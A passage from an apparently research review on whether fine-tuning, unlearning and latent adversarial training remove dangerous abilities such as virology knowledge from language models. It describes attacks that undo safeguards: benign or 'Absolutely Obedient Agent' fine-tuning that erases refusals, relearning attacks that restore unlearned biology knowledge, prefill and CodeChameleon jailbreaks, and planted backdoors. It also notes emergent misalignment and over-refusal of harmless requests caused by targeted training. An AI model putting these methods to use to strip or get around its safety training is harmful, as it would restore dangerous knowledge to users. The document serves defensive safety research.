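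The coding models are the closest match to a passively narrowed assistant. Qwen2.5-Coder showed low to moderate forgetting after further pretraining on code. The OpenCodeReasoner models, whose later training data was narrower, forgot much more. However, Harmon and colleagues suspect that much of this loss came from weaker instruction following. When a question had numbers as its options, the models gave the number instead of the required letter, and related models put their answers inside Python code. Marking such answers wrong overstates how much the model has forgotten.

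The type of training may also affect how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) or reinforcement learning. They repeated this with dozens of settings and checked each resulting model on six unrelated tests. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the other scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

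They could predict the loss from how far training had shifted the model's answers to prompts from the new task. Their measure, the KL divergence, is

Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)),

where *p*(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, *q*(*y*) is the fine-tuned model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. Averaged over the prompts, it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network. Reinforcement learning keeps it low because the model practices on answers it already tends to give. In the image network, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that required the smallest shift.

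This counts against passive narrowing, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve coding. A model that already codes well also needs only a small shift. Later work mostly agrees. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning caused almost no loss of instruction following. But *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that models lost some of their success on individual mathematics and coding problems during reinforcement learning and did not regain it. Harmon and colleagues saw similar amounts of forgetting from both kinds of training, though the released models they compared also differed in their data.

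### Refusals fade first

Narrow fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, which developers want to keep. Casper's point that even harmless examples can undo safety training came from a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues repeated one of Qi's experiments by training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that recast it as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%, then rose to about 99% after training on ten refusals.

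Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied the harmless case on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions with only 200 training steps each. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main group of seven models, this happened in 15 of 21 versions trained on a set of programming instructions. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not have this effect. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the same mathematics problems in one of the same models, so the details of the training must matter.

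Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models refuse less because they can no longer tell which requests are harmful. They trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token before the answer, harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side. In the models with weakened refusals, the probe at this second position typically missed 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The separation was less complete for requests from other sources. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns recognition into refusal.

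These probes measure whether a model recognizes harm, not whether it still knows how to cause it. The evidence on dangerous knowledge is indirect and comes from the other experiments, where facts and skills outlasted much longer fine-tuning. Knowledge would be expected to outlast refusal if refusal is a thin layer added late in training, while knowledge of virology comes from pretraining. A developer who relies only on fine-tuning a model on code to narrow it may therefore get a model that still knows virology and is more willing to share that knowledge.

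Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and they call the effect emergent misalignment.

### Whether developers can count on forgetting

Developers cannot rely on unplanned forgetting as a safety measure. Most of what looks like forgetting in these experiments is suppression. The permanent loss affects whichever abilities happen to share weights with the new task, whether or not they are dangerous.

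Very long training on code might still erase a model's knowledge of virology, since the lasting damage that Palit and colleagues measured kept accumulating. Researchers could test this with the models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained with and without dangerous biology. They could fine-tune both kinds on code alone for a billion tokens, then ten billion, then a hundred billion, and run the same relearning attack on both at each stage. They would need to use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in separate runs, and try several learning rates.

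If the unfiltered model eventually needed about as much retraining as the filtered one to relearn biology, while still coding well, forgetting would amount to removal, and the number of fine-tuning tokens would measure how much training that takes. If it still relearned biology much faster than the filtered model after a hundred billion tokens of fine-tuning, a fifth of the number used in these models' main pretraining stage, fine-tuning on the intended use would be too weak to narrow a model with any reasonable amount of training.

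## Does targeted unlearning survive relearning attacks?

Fine-tuning a model on wanted tasks leaves most of its other abilities in place, so a developer who wants a coding model to lose its knowledge of virology may do better to train against that knowledge directly. This is called unlearning. Unlearning methods differ mainly in what they train the model to do on the forget set, the data representing the knowledge to be removed.

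### Three training objectives

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It minimizes

−*L*(forget) + α *L*(retain),

where *L* is the model's prediction error on each set and α sets how much the retain set counts. The model learns to give the forgotten text a low probability. Its error on a token is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, which has no upper limit. Lowering a probability from 1% to 0.01% doubles the error from 4.6 to 9.2, so training can keep pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and this can damage other abilities. Setting α to 0 gives plain gradient ascent. Many researchers now use a variant called negative preference optimization (NPO), whose push fades once the text is much less likely than it was in the original model.

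Maximum-entropy unlearning has a fixed target. On the forget set, it trains the model to spread its probability evenly over every possible next token, by maximizing the entropy

−Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of token *y*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each would end up at 0.001%. The model then favors no answer, whereas gradient difference can teach it to avoid the right answer, which takes some information about what the right answer is.

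Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on the model's activations instead of its output. It minimizes

Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c u*‖² + α Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖².

The left-hand sum runs over the tokens of the forget set and the right-hand sum over those of the retain set. *h*(*t*) is the model's activation at a chosen layer for token *t*, *h*₀(*t*) is the original model's activation there, *u* is a random direction and *c* sets its length. So when the model processes text about virology, its later layers receive much the same meaningless pattern whatever the question, and it tends to output gibberish. Its activations on other text should stay as they were.

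### Testing for hidden facts

RMU can bring a model's WMDP score close to guessing, but that doesn't show whether the facts are still in the weights. Probes may also miss facts that remain there, because they read the activations, which RMU scrambles. A relearning attack changes the weights, which makes it the most severe test in common use.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) compares several attacks on a recent unlearning method. The tests use a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model facts about invented authors and then try to remove those facts. The probability of the forgotten answers rose from 0.29% to 0.35% under a jailbreak, 0.62% when the attack switched languages, and 2.66% after relearning.

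A relearning attack can also mislead if it teaches the model the answers. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that becomes less effective when the tester fine-tunes the model on the forget set. But a model that had lost those facts would also do better after being trained on them again, so this result alone can't show whether the method removed the facts or only hid them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning contain no information about the fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning that date should not differ in any predictable way. Formally, if *Y* is the answer and *U*(θ) is the weights after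 unlearning, the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) should be zero.

Nobody can directly measure whether a large model still holds facts it was trained to forget. Deeb and Roger therefore split the forgotten facts at random into two groups, fine-tuned the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other. If the tested facts come back, the model must still have had them after unlearning. Zheng and colleagues similarly retrained a model on half of their invented people and asked it about the rest.

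This test works only if the facts in one group don't help anyone guess those in the other. Deeb and Roger therefore removed duplicates and skill-based questions from WMDP. They also used invented birthdays and the dates of twentieth-century events. As a check, they took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on four-fifths of them. It got at most 31.2% of the others right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

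The test can still miss facts that a method has hidden one by one, each in its own part of the network. Deeb and Roger tried a version of this by training a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. The model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning soon brought it back to 83%.

### What the attacks of 2024 recovered

In their main experiment, Deeb and Roger used several methods to unlearn facts from Llama 3 8B, allowing each to reduce accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 questions for up to six passes, tried six learning rates, and tested it on 157 other questions. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, this attack raised accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This held for RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers.

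That ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still reach 42% of that score by guessing. A model that reached 88% would have recovered about 79% of the knowledge, which still supports the conclusion that most of the facts were there. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, they could recover most of the forgotten dates.

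Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. On the invented birthdays, gradient difference kept the recovered share below 35%. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also add their facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make a method look more durable than it would be when used to remove knowledge from pretraining.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed much less data. They attacked a version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, to which Li and colleagues had applied RMU. This had cut the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9% and its MMLU score by one point. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which were unrelated to the forgotten material, raised the biology score to 61.6% and lowered the MMLU score by less than two points.

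They ran the same attack on a version of the model that they had trained only to refuse questions on these subjects. Its score rose from 27.9% to 57.0%, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training. RMU did less damage to the model's general knowledge, though, since refusal training had lowered its MMLU score by more than eight points.

An attacker doesn't need specially written material to recover unlearned knowledge. In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs via Benign Relearning*, Hu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on public medical articles, and it could then produce harmful knowledge about biological weapons.

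These findings concern methods from 2024 and earlier, but the weakness has persisted. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, again reports that a small amount of training can restore what a model appeared to forget. Other researchers have designed methods specifically to withstand relearning.

### Training against the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a form of the meta-learning that Casper suggested. At each training step, it simulates several steps of hostile fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model would be afterward, and adjusts the current weights to reduce that harm. Łucki and colleagues noted in 2024 that TAR stopped some fine-tuning attacks but had no effect on others.

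Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, have since tested TAR independently. They attacked 21 open models, including a version of Llama 3 8B that TAR's designers had protected, in nine ways with 40 settings for each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They graded the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific help. The most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a defense meant to make hostile fine-tuning backfire, and found both vulnerable. However, both papers tested whether refusals survive, so they are only indirect evidence about whether removed knowledge can be relearned.

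Representation noising tries to replace a model's activations for harmful text with noise. Deeb and Roger tested a model that the method's designers had treated this way. They fine-tuned it with a wider range of settings than in their other tests, and it became as accurate as the original model did after the same fine-tuning.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights one step toward relearning before computing each unlearning update, to make the forgetting hold for nearby weights too. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) combined SAM with NPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They stopped unlearning once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount, a KL divergence of 0.01. Then they fine-tuned the model for ten passes on related facts and recorded the highest probability per token that it gave to the correct answers on held-out biology questions. This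 was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% with NPO alone and 15.6% with SAM added, so adding SAM made unlearning slightly less effective. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that SAM's benefits were small and inconsistent, and often came with damage to other abilities.

### Why the ability comes back

A likely explanation is that unlearning leaves the old circuits in place and only blocks their expression. Łucki and colleagues found evidence of this in the RMU model. When they deleted the 0.9% of its weights chosen for their part in suppressing the forgotten answers, the model's biology score rose from 29.9% to 54.0% without retraining.

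In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough that they could read the circuits directly. Each network learned to recognize several patterns, such as four particular inputs all being on. The researchers then used gradient ascent to make it miss one pattern. The weights that encoded that pattern hardly changed. Their cosine distance from the originals was 0.000, where 1 would mean no resemblance.

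Fine-tuning only on the other patterns restored the missing one in 46% of the networks within 60 passes, by almost exactly reversing the earlier change to their weights. It restored the pattern in none of the networks that Kodama and colleagues had instead distilled without it.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the same thing in language models. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. A positive product means the neuron makes the answer more likely. After the models unlearned facts about celebrities, the neurons that had made the right answers more likely mostly kept their influence, while others had started making those answers less likely.

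Their own method, SSIUU, penalizes creating this opposition, so training has to weaken the original neurons instead. They tested it on Llama 3.2 3B by fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten facts and asking about the rest. Accuracy on those questions was 0% for every method before this fine-tuning. Afterward it was 68% with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU, 18% with NPO and 15% with SSIUU. The questions have three options, so scores under 33% show no recovery. Accuracy on retained facts fell least with SSIUU, from 89% to 85%, and fell to 78% with NPO and RMU.

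Unlearning can also fail by damaging a general concept instead of the targeted fact. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, give the example of making a model forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening that fact, or by damaging the model's representation of the word "capital". In a small Llama model, they estimated that unlearning the French capital also unlearned the Spanish one 84% as strongly. An attacker who then fine-tunes the model on other capitals repairs the general concept, which also restores the fact about Paris.

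Xiao and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the directions along which the model's activations vary most across the forget set, known as its principal components. Gradient ascent mainly changed activations along the leading components, which many texts share, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In their simplified theory, an attack of *T* steps reverses a share

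1 − exp(−*c* σ² *T*)

of the change along a component, where σ² is the variance of the activations along it and *c* is a constant. By the time an attack has undone 90% of the change along one component, it has undone only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

### Removing only what is specific

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), Sondej and Yang's method, avoids these shared directions. Before it computes an update, it subtracts from each activation *a* its part along the leading components:

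*a*′ = *a* − Σ (*a* · *v*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is a direction of length 1 for component *i*. It treats the gradients the same way. What remains should be specific to the facts in the forget set. CIR then trains the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer thought to store most factual knowledge, to stop producing their original outputs.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B. They stopped unlearning once the model's error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, then attacked the model with 100 passes of fine-tuning on separate facts. CIR reduced the biology score after the attack 80 times as much as circuit breaking did, and the cybersecurity score 30 times as much, even though they had let circuit breaking do 30 times as much damage to general performance. The multiples are so large mainly because circuit breaking barely reduced either score.

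Xiao and colleagues tested CIR and their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), on the same model. MCU subtracts the leading components from the activations that the training objective measures, so that they don't affect the objective. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 80% of the forgotten biology facts and tested it on the other 20%. The scores below are percentages.

| Method | Biology before the attack | Biology after the attack | MMLU |
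|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| MLP training alone | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP training with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP training with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With scores corrected for guessing, the attack restored about 64% of the original biology knowledge in the RMU model, 12% in the model with MLP training and CIR, and 4% once MCU was added. The combination did less well on cybersecurity, where the attack raised the unlearned model's score from 25.9% to 31.6%, compared with an original score of 57.6%. After the same correction, 31.6% corresponds to about a fifth of the original knowledge.

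RepSelect, the successor to CIR, shrinks the shared directions in the weight gradients instead of removing them completely. It first trains a small temporary add-on that brings out the unwanted behavior, so that unlearning can act on it even when it is normally hidden. In the test where NPO ended at 14.8% and the original model at 16.8%, the attack raised RepSelect's answer probability from 2.0% to 3.8%. MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text raised the probability to just 2.1%, so the harmless material that worked for Hu and colleagues had almost no effect here.

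Sondej and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and five datasets. After the attack, the reduction in answer probability from RepSelect was always at least four times the reduction from the best of five older methods. When they let unlearning do 30 times as much damage to predictions on Wikipedia text, answer probability after the attack fell to 0.5%, but the model lost about 22 points on MMLU.

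RepSelect did less well on tendencies. On a dataset of answers that condone cruelty to animals, the probability per token after the attack was only about 13% below the original model's. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds across tokens, making a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely. But a model can express the same cruelty in many ways, so the probability of one wording is weak evidence of how often it would give a harmful answer.

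### How strong the new evidence is

These results are much better than those of 2024, and they weaken the view that no edit can remove an ability without a lot of compute. The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* states that view most directly, arguing that an ability is "distributed across the weights in whatever way was useful", so removing it means reorganizing the network, which takes a lot of compute. CIR and RepSelect take minutes on a single processor. If they really remove facts, at least some knowledge must be easier to isolate than the post suggests.

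But the tests are small. Sondej and Yang's filter, which Xiao and colleagues also followed, leaves at most 189 biology questions. A held-out fifth is fewer than 40 questions, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Biology and security experts would have to compile the list, and publishing it would be dangerous.

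The forget set may also have to cover many languages. By the same estimate as for the capitals, unlearning the capital of France in English carried over about half as strongly to German and hardly at all to Portuguese.

The attacks are also small. The attacks on RepSelect used ten passes over 282 short sentences, well under a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens. The best figures for MCU and RepSelect come from their own designers and may get worse when outsiders attack the methods, as happened with the earlier defenses that Casper and colleagues surveyed.

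### What would show removal

Convincing evidence that unlearning survives relearning attacks would start with Deeb and Roger's test. After the most successful of many attacks, the unlearned model should do no better on the held-out facts than a model that never learned them and received the same fine-tuning. This is a better standard than chance accuracy (25%), because fine-tuning can also teach a model how to guess. Some of the apparent recovery on cybersecurity may be better guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which Sondej and Yang's attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others.

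Passing this test would show that the facts were gone, but not that they would be slow to relearn. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even zero mutual information at release can't guarantee slow recovery, because recovery also depends on how the attack changes the weights. A developer who publishes weights would therefore also have to compare how fast the unlearned model and an oracle learn the forgotten material itself. Matching the oracle's answers before the attack wouldn't be enough, because Lee and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate an oracle's outputs still relearned faster than the oracle.

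Both comparisons should use attacks as large as O'Brien and colleagues', and the model should still do its intended job well. Their unfiltered model would be a good one for testing RepSelect or MCU, since its filtered counterpart can serve as the oracle.

Removal is harder to test for skills than for facts. Deeb and Roger note that their method doesn't suit an ability such as coding, because practice on some problems helps with others even if the model has lost the skill. A developer who tries to remove a model's hacking ability could measure how long relearning takes, but would have no clear way to tell whether the training had recovered a hidden skill or taught it again.

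## Does latent adversarial training remove unforeseen abilities?

Unlearning needs a forget set, so it can only target dangers someone has named. Latent adversarial training (LAT), one of the methods on Casper's 2023 list, might not need a forget set. Casper has since worked with several groups of researchers to test it.

### Disturbing the activations

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model fail, but it can cover only a tiny part of what users might type, since there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), anyone with access to an image classifier's weights can still easily find images that fool it, despite over 9,000 papers on the problem.

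LAT moves the search inside the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model at a chosen layer. The part before it, *f*, turns an input *x*ᵢ into activations, and the part after it, *g*, turns those into an output. Training then solves

min(θ) Σᵢ max(δᵢ) *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

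*L* is the error compared with the right output *y*ᵢ, and θ is the model's weights. The disturbance δᵢ is a list of numbers added to the activations, and ε limits its size. The inner step (max) finds the disturbance that increases the error most, and the outer step (min) adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

For a coding model, one training step would start with a batch of programming questions and good answers. A program runs the questions through the model's early layers and adds a small disturbance to the activations. It then changes the disturbance in the direction that raises the error fastest, and shrinks it if it exceeds ε. After a few of these updates (O'Brien and colleagues used four), the program holds the disturbance fixed and adjusts the weights to make the good answers more likely despite it. The next training step needs a new disturbance because the model may now withstand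 the old one.

### Why this might reach hidden failures

Casper and colleagues disturb a model's activations as a substitute for inputs that developers cannot find, although few attackers can disturb activations directly. Even if nobody can guess the phrase that triggers a backdoor, a search over activations might find the internal state that the phrase produces. The search can also improve the disturbance in small steps, whereas a prompt changes by at least one token at a time.

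Some evidence supports this reasoning. Che, Casper and colleagues attacked 65 versions of a model that had unlearned dangerous biology (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025). Versions more vulnerable to disturbed activations also tended to be more vulnerable to hostile prompts.

### Untargeted and targeted training

The objective above is for untargeted LAT, the passive version. The disturbance can spoil the right answer in any way, so training requires only examples of the wanted task. In targeted LAT, the active version, the developer also supplies examples of a bad output, *b*ᵢ, and the inner step looks for the disturbance that minimizes

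*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *b*ᵢ),

which makes the bad output as likely as possible. The outer step then makes the good output more likely and the bad one less likely under that disturbance. Someone therefore has to name the behavior, but not the prompts that trigger it.

The untargeted objective does not reward a model for losing abilities outside its intended use. The hope is that perturbations will spoil programming answers by activating unrelated circuits, which training will then weaken. But training can also reduce the error by making the programming circuits harder to disrupt, leaving the model's virology knowledge unchanged.

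### The first experiments

Casper and colleagues came closest to testing passive narrowing in an experiment with Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight backdoors, each of which made it produce nonsense after a keyword. Then they fine-tuned it on desirable examples alone, using LAT, random disturbances, or adversarial training on the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens).

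The experiment was repeated with two datasets. With the first, LAT made the model forget more of the harmful text than embedding training did, for the same effect on harmless text. With the second, the wanted and unwanted examples were so similar that no method separated them. The backdoors were the same in both cases, but LAT removed them better than embedding training with one dataset and worse with the other. With some settings, all three kinds of training strengthened the backdoors.

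LAT did best on an image classifier with eight backdoors. Casper and colleagues scored each method on how well it combined accuracy on ordinary images with accuracy under 18 kinds of attack not used in training. LAT improved this score 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage was about 1%. None of these tests included a relearning attack, so they can't show whether LAT removed anything.

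Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested targeted LAT on three problems, starting with jailbreaks. In one attack, the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. This succeeded 49% of the time against Llama 3 8B Instruct, 14% after additional refusal training, and 7% when that training also disturbed the embeddings and four layers. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Untargeted LAT did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

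The second problem was removing backdoors from five models without knowing the triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, with and without LAT. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, answers to prompts containing the trigger scored −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after ordinary training and 2.7 after training with LAT. Without the trigger, both trained versions scored about 4.3. LAT thus removed most of the trigger's effect, although the trigger was absent from the LAT training data. But that data included examples of harmful text, so only the trigger was unforeseen.

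For the third problem, they added LAT to gradient ascent and to RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations, to remove dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. They then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the forget set. Without LAT, this closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model's score, compared with 59.9% with LAT. After retraining, the RMU model scored 50.3% on biology without LAT and 43.0% with it, while the original model scored 62.5%. After correcting for guessing, the retraining had restored about half of the original biology knowledge even with LAT. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the difference between 50.3% and 43.0% could be due to chance.

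### What later tests found

Che and colleagues ran a stronger test of the same combination. They used several methods to unlearn dangerous biology from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, such as fine-tuning or disturbing the activations. The table gives WMDP biology and MMLU scores as percentages. Circuit breakers, in the last row, are a related method.

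| Method | Before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 |

The best tampering attack raised the score by 31 points for RMU alone and 32 points for RMU with LAT, so LAT added no protection. With LAT, about 87% of the original knowledge, corrected for guessing, was available after the attack. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Casper, who helped develop LAT, also worked on this study, which makes bias against the method less likely.

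O'Brien and colleagues added LAT to circuit breaking in their own models. Circuit breaking performed about equally well overall with and without LAT, though the version with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

Recent work has improved LAT as a defense against jailbreaks. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested targeted LAT on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored how helpful each answer to a harmful request was, from 0 to 100. For Llama 3, targeted LAT cut the score from 29.8 to 4.5 under an attack that adds an optimized string of text to the prompt. But it only cut the score from 22.3 to 19.2 under CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task. The other two models showed the same weakness.

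Chen and colleagues blame the narrowness of the training. Each disturbance in targeted LAT aims at one fixed harmful answer, so the model is repeatedly trained against similar behavior. Their method instead finds 64 disturbances at once in an early layer, favoring sets that push a later layer's activations strongly and in different directions. Some of these disturbances made the model role-play, switch languages or write code, though nobody had specified those behaviors. After training against the disturbances, the three models scored between 6 and 9 under CodeChameleon.

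This is the best evidence so far that LAT can prepare a model for attacks that nobody listed. However, the method still trains the model to refuse a list of harmful requests. It helps the model withstand more kinds of jailbreaks, but it doesn't let the developer target more abilities.

### Why robustness isn't removal

A model can satisfy the LAT objective without losing any knowledge. It has to give the good output under every disturbance within the limit, which it can do by making its refusals harder to disrupt. For example, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) describes a variant that trains the model to refuse even when the internal features behind refusal are disabled. The resulting model has more than one way to refuse, but it may retain as much knowledge of explosives as before.

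Fine-tuning can then undo the refusal, because it changes the model in ways that LAT did not prepare it for. LAT keeps the weights fixed while it searches for a disturbance, whereas a relearning attack changes weights throughout the network. When Che and colleagues analyzed which attacks worked on which models, hostile fine-tuning showed a different pattern of success from all the other attacks. Resistance to prompts is therefore a poor guide to resistance to retraining. A developer can also train against disturbances to the weights, an approach that *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) connects with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). But SAM gave little protection against relearning in tests by Sondej and Xiao and their colleagues.

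The same doubt applies to circuit breakers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, while its activations on other text stay the same. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this cut the average success rate of plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. Zou and colleagues say the method removes the model's ability to produce harmful outputs. But Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate with a few simple changes to an attack on the embeddings. The 66% in the table also shows that most of the biology knowledge remained.

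### Choosing the layer and the limit

LAT's results depend heavily on where the disturbance is applied and how large it can be. Casper and colleagues got their best results in language models from early layers, such as the fourth of 32 in Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues usually did better by disturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own size limit. A disturbance near the output can force almost any word, whatever the model has learned, so training against it may do little to change the circuits that produce the behavior.

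If ε is too small, the search may never reach the state that a backdoor produces. If it is too large, the disturbance can obscure the prompt so much that the model can no longer identify the user's request. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B was most robust at a strength of 15. Stronger disturbances made it slightly less robust and more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, they used a strength of 1.5.

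Nobody has a principled way to choose these settings. Casper and colleagues picked the layer by trying several and comparing the results on ordinary data and on attacks. A developer can test settings this way only against failures it already knows about, and the settings that work best for those may be wrong for unknown ones.

Targeted LAT can also make a model too cautious. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama 3's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive requests from 10% to 38%, while their own method raised it to 20%. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no such refusals in the same model, but they used a different set of harmless requests.

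Even with good settings, training covers only disturbances within the limit. Chen and colleagues also point out that adding a disturbance to the activations explores only straight-line changes around the model's normal states. Real jailbreaks may change those states in more complicated ways.

### Telling removal from stronger suppression

To test whether LAT removes unforeseen abilities, researchers could apply the untargeted form to O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, using only programming examples. Biology would stand in for the unforeseen danger, so they could not use it to choose which layer to disturb or how large the disturbances can be. They would also fine-tune a second copy on the same examples without disturbances, to measure how much forgetting ordinary fine-tuning causes.

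The researchers could then look for hidden knowledge with a single disturbance, much larger than the training limit. They would optimize it to bring out correct answers to half of the biology questions and test it on the other half. This fixed disturbance couldn't contain the answers to the second half, whereas one fitted separately to each question could force the right answer. Che and colleagues likewise designed each of their attacks to work on any prompt. If the score on the second half rose well above that of the filtered model under the same kind of attack, LAT would only have suppressed the knowledge.

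If the score didn't rise, the model might still hold the knowledge in a form that no single disturbance can bring out. The researchers would therefore also need to run Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts on the LAT model, the copy trained without disturbances and the filtered model. LAT would have removed the knowledge if the copy trained without disturbances recovered most of the facts, while the LAT model did no better than the filtered model and took about as long to relearn the material. If the LAT model withstood the disturbance but recovered the facts after fine-tuning, it would only have learned to suppress the knowledge more strongly.

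## What do pruning and quantization remove?

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights, whereas unlearning and latent adversarial training only adjust them, so an ability that depended on the deleted weights may be harder to recover. Companies already prune and quantize models to make them cheaper to run, so narrowing a model this way would add little to their work. But pruning can remove virology from a coding model without harming its coding ability only if virology uses parts of the network that coding doesn't need.

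### Choosing what to delete

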